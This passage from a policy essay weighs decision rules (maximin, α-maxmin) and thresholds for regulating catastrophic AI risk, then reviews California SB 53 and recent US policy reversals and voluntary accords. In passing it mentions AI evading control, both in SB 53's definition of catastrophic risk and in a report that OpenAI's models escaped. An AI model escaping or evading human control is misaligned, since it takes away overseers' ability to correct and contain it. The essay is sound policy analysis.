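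Economists have objected that maximin assumes an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein answers that this would be true only if people knew the probabilities. He gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare, since officials can often put a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. He doubts that anyone can give even a range for AI, and sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm within 50 years is 10 or 60 percent.

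The hardest condition to meet in the case of AI is that little is lost by playing safe. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more." The main opposing view in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the duty to regulate AI, is that of John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against" regulating AI for existential risk now because it would obstruct progress. A society that tried to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe could also run out of money for dangers it knows to be likely. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

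Tokson calls AI a prime example of where to apply maximin, and argues that the rule justifies regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. Taken literally, maximin doesn't justify such regulation, because it compares options only by their worst possible outcomes. A safety law that cuts the chance of extinction from 3 to 2.7 percent leaves extinction as the worst outcome, so the rule gives no reason to prefer having the law. It would favor only a measure that removed the possibility of extinction altogether, and no one knows how to design one short of stopping development everywhere.

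Farber describes a more flexible method, α-maxmin, which avoids this problem. The analyst calculates the expected result under the most pessimistic and the most optimistic credible estimates, then averages the two:

score = α × pessimistic result + (1 − α) × optimistic result

Here α is the weight on the pessimistic estimate. The $2 trillion delay yields a net gain of $8.2 trillion if the risk is 3 percent and a net loss of $0.7 trillion if it is 0.38 percent. The delay therefore passes if α is at least 8 percent. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can understand the judgments it requires, which are what the best and worst credible cases are and how pessimistic to be.

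Neither method would keep policy steady. A president who dislikes regulation can call the worst case unrealistic, emphasize the lost gains or choose a lower α. But voters could see that the disagreement is about how cautious to be, which they are entitled to decide, whereas an official probability would make it look like a technical dispute.

### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

Regulators could also set a threshold, a predefined level at which a developer must take extra precautions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds:

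- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for a biological weapon. Developers can test for it, though danger also depends on who has access and what defenses exist.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. It measures what society cares about most directly, but the estimates it needs are unreliable.

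Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. But regulators disagree widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million for moving dangerous goods in Britain to one in 100 billion for certain installations and tunnels in Switzerland. This 100,000-fold range is wider than the 27-fold gap between the American carbon figures. It reflects differences between countries and industries rather than reversals by one government, so it shows that an arbitrary limit can last.

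A numerical limit on AI risk would require the same disputed probabilities as a dollar valuation, and it would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would choose an acceptable risk, trace how particular capabilities could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk becomes too high. The developer would then test whether its models reach that level. They say the risk estimates should "inform" decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

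Capability thresholds make better triggers for policy than official valuations, because whether a test result crosses one doesn't depend on the president's view of discount rates. But companies have written their own thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in April 2025, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that can change its threshold when a model approaches it has much the same freedom as a president who can change the social cost of carbon.

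Compute thresholds are harder to manipulate, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends them as possibly the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. But it defends them mainly for light duties such as registration, where a mistake does little harm. For rules that would stop a company from releasing a model, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis.

Thresholds also miss harms that nobody can foresee. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that rules built on risk management can't prevent such harms, and a dollar valuation can't account for them either. This favors requirements that don't depend on naming the danger in advance, such as prompt reporting of incidents.

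### What California wrote into law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (2025), combines several of these ideas. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

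These numbers also depend on judgment. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50. But changing the enacted number requires another law. The act also requires a state department to recommend every year from January 2027 whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, in case they become outdated.

The harm threshold is the steadiest part of the law, but it demands the least because it doesn't limit how much risk a company may take. A developer must publish and follow its own capability thresholds, and it may revise them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California law sets no standard for how safe a frontier model must be before release.

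| Basis for policy | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Official dollar value | The president | An order or memorandum |
| Compute threshold in an executive order | The president | Another order |
| A company's capability threshold | The company | A new version, with published reasons in California |
| Harm and compute thresholds in SB 53 | California's legislature | A new law |

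A state law is still vulnerable to federal challenge, however. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting state AI laws, including California's. New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a challenge to one law would not automatically remove the rest.

### Reversals that needed no number

American AI policy has changed a great deal without any official valuation of catastrophic risk. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies in 2023 and then signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report their safety tests. In July 2024 the White House said that agencies had completed every action due within 270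 days on schedule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the same day he disbanded the carbon working group for the second time.

The order and SB 53 used the same compute threshold, so the threshold can't explain why SB 53 is still in force and the order is not. Their legal form can, because the order was an executive action that a president revoked with a signature, while SB 53 is a statute.

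Policy then changed again under the same president. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House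 is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

OpenAI changed its position too. It had opposed SB 53, but after its models escaped, it asked California to strengthen the law. The incident changed the company's view of regulation without any revised estimate of the risk.

These cases weaken the argument against a valuation in one respect. If political will alone can end a policy, removing the dollar figure won't make the policy last. President Biden never based his order on a dollar figure, so a steady figure wouldn't have saved it.

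An unstable figure can still do harm of its own when the law requires the government to give reasons for a decision. A president can revoke an order or let a voluntary accord lapse without showing that the benefits exceed the costs. But an agency that repeals a regulation has to explain why, and it can cite a smaller official figure as a reason. The smaller estimate of climate damage made repealing the methane limits look economically sound until a court examined how the agency had reached that estimate, although the estimate wasn't the original motive for the repeal.
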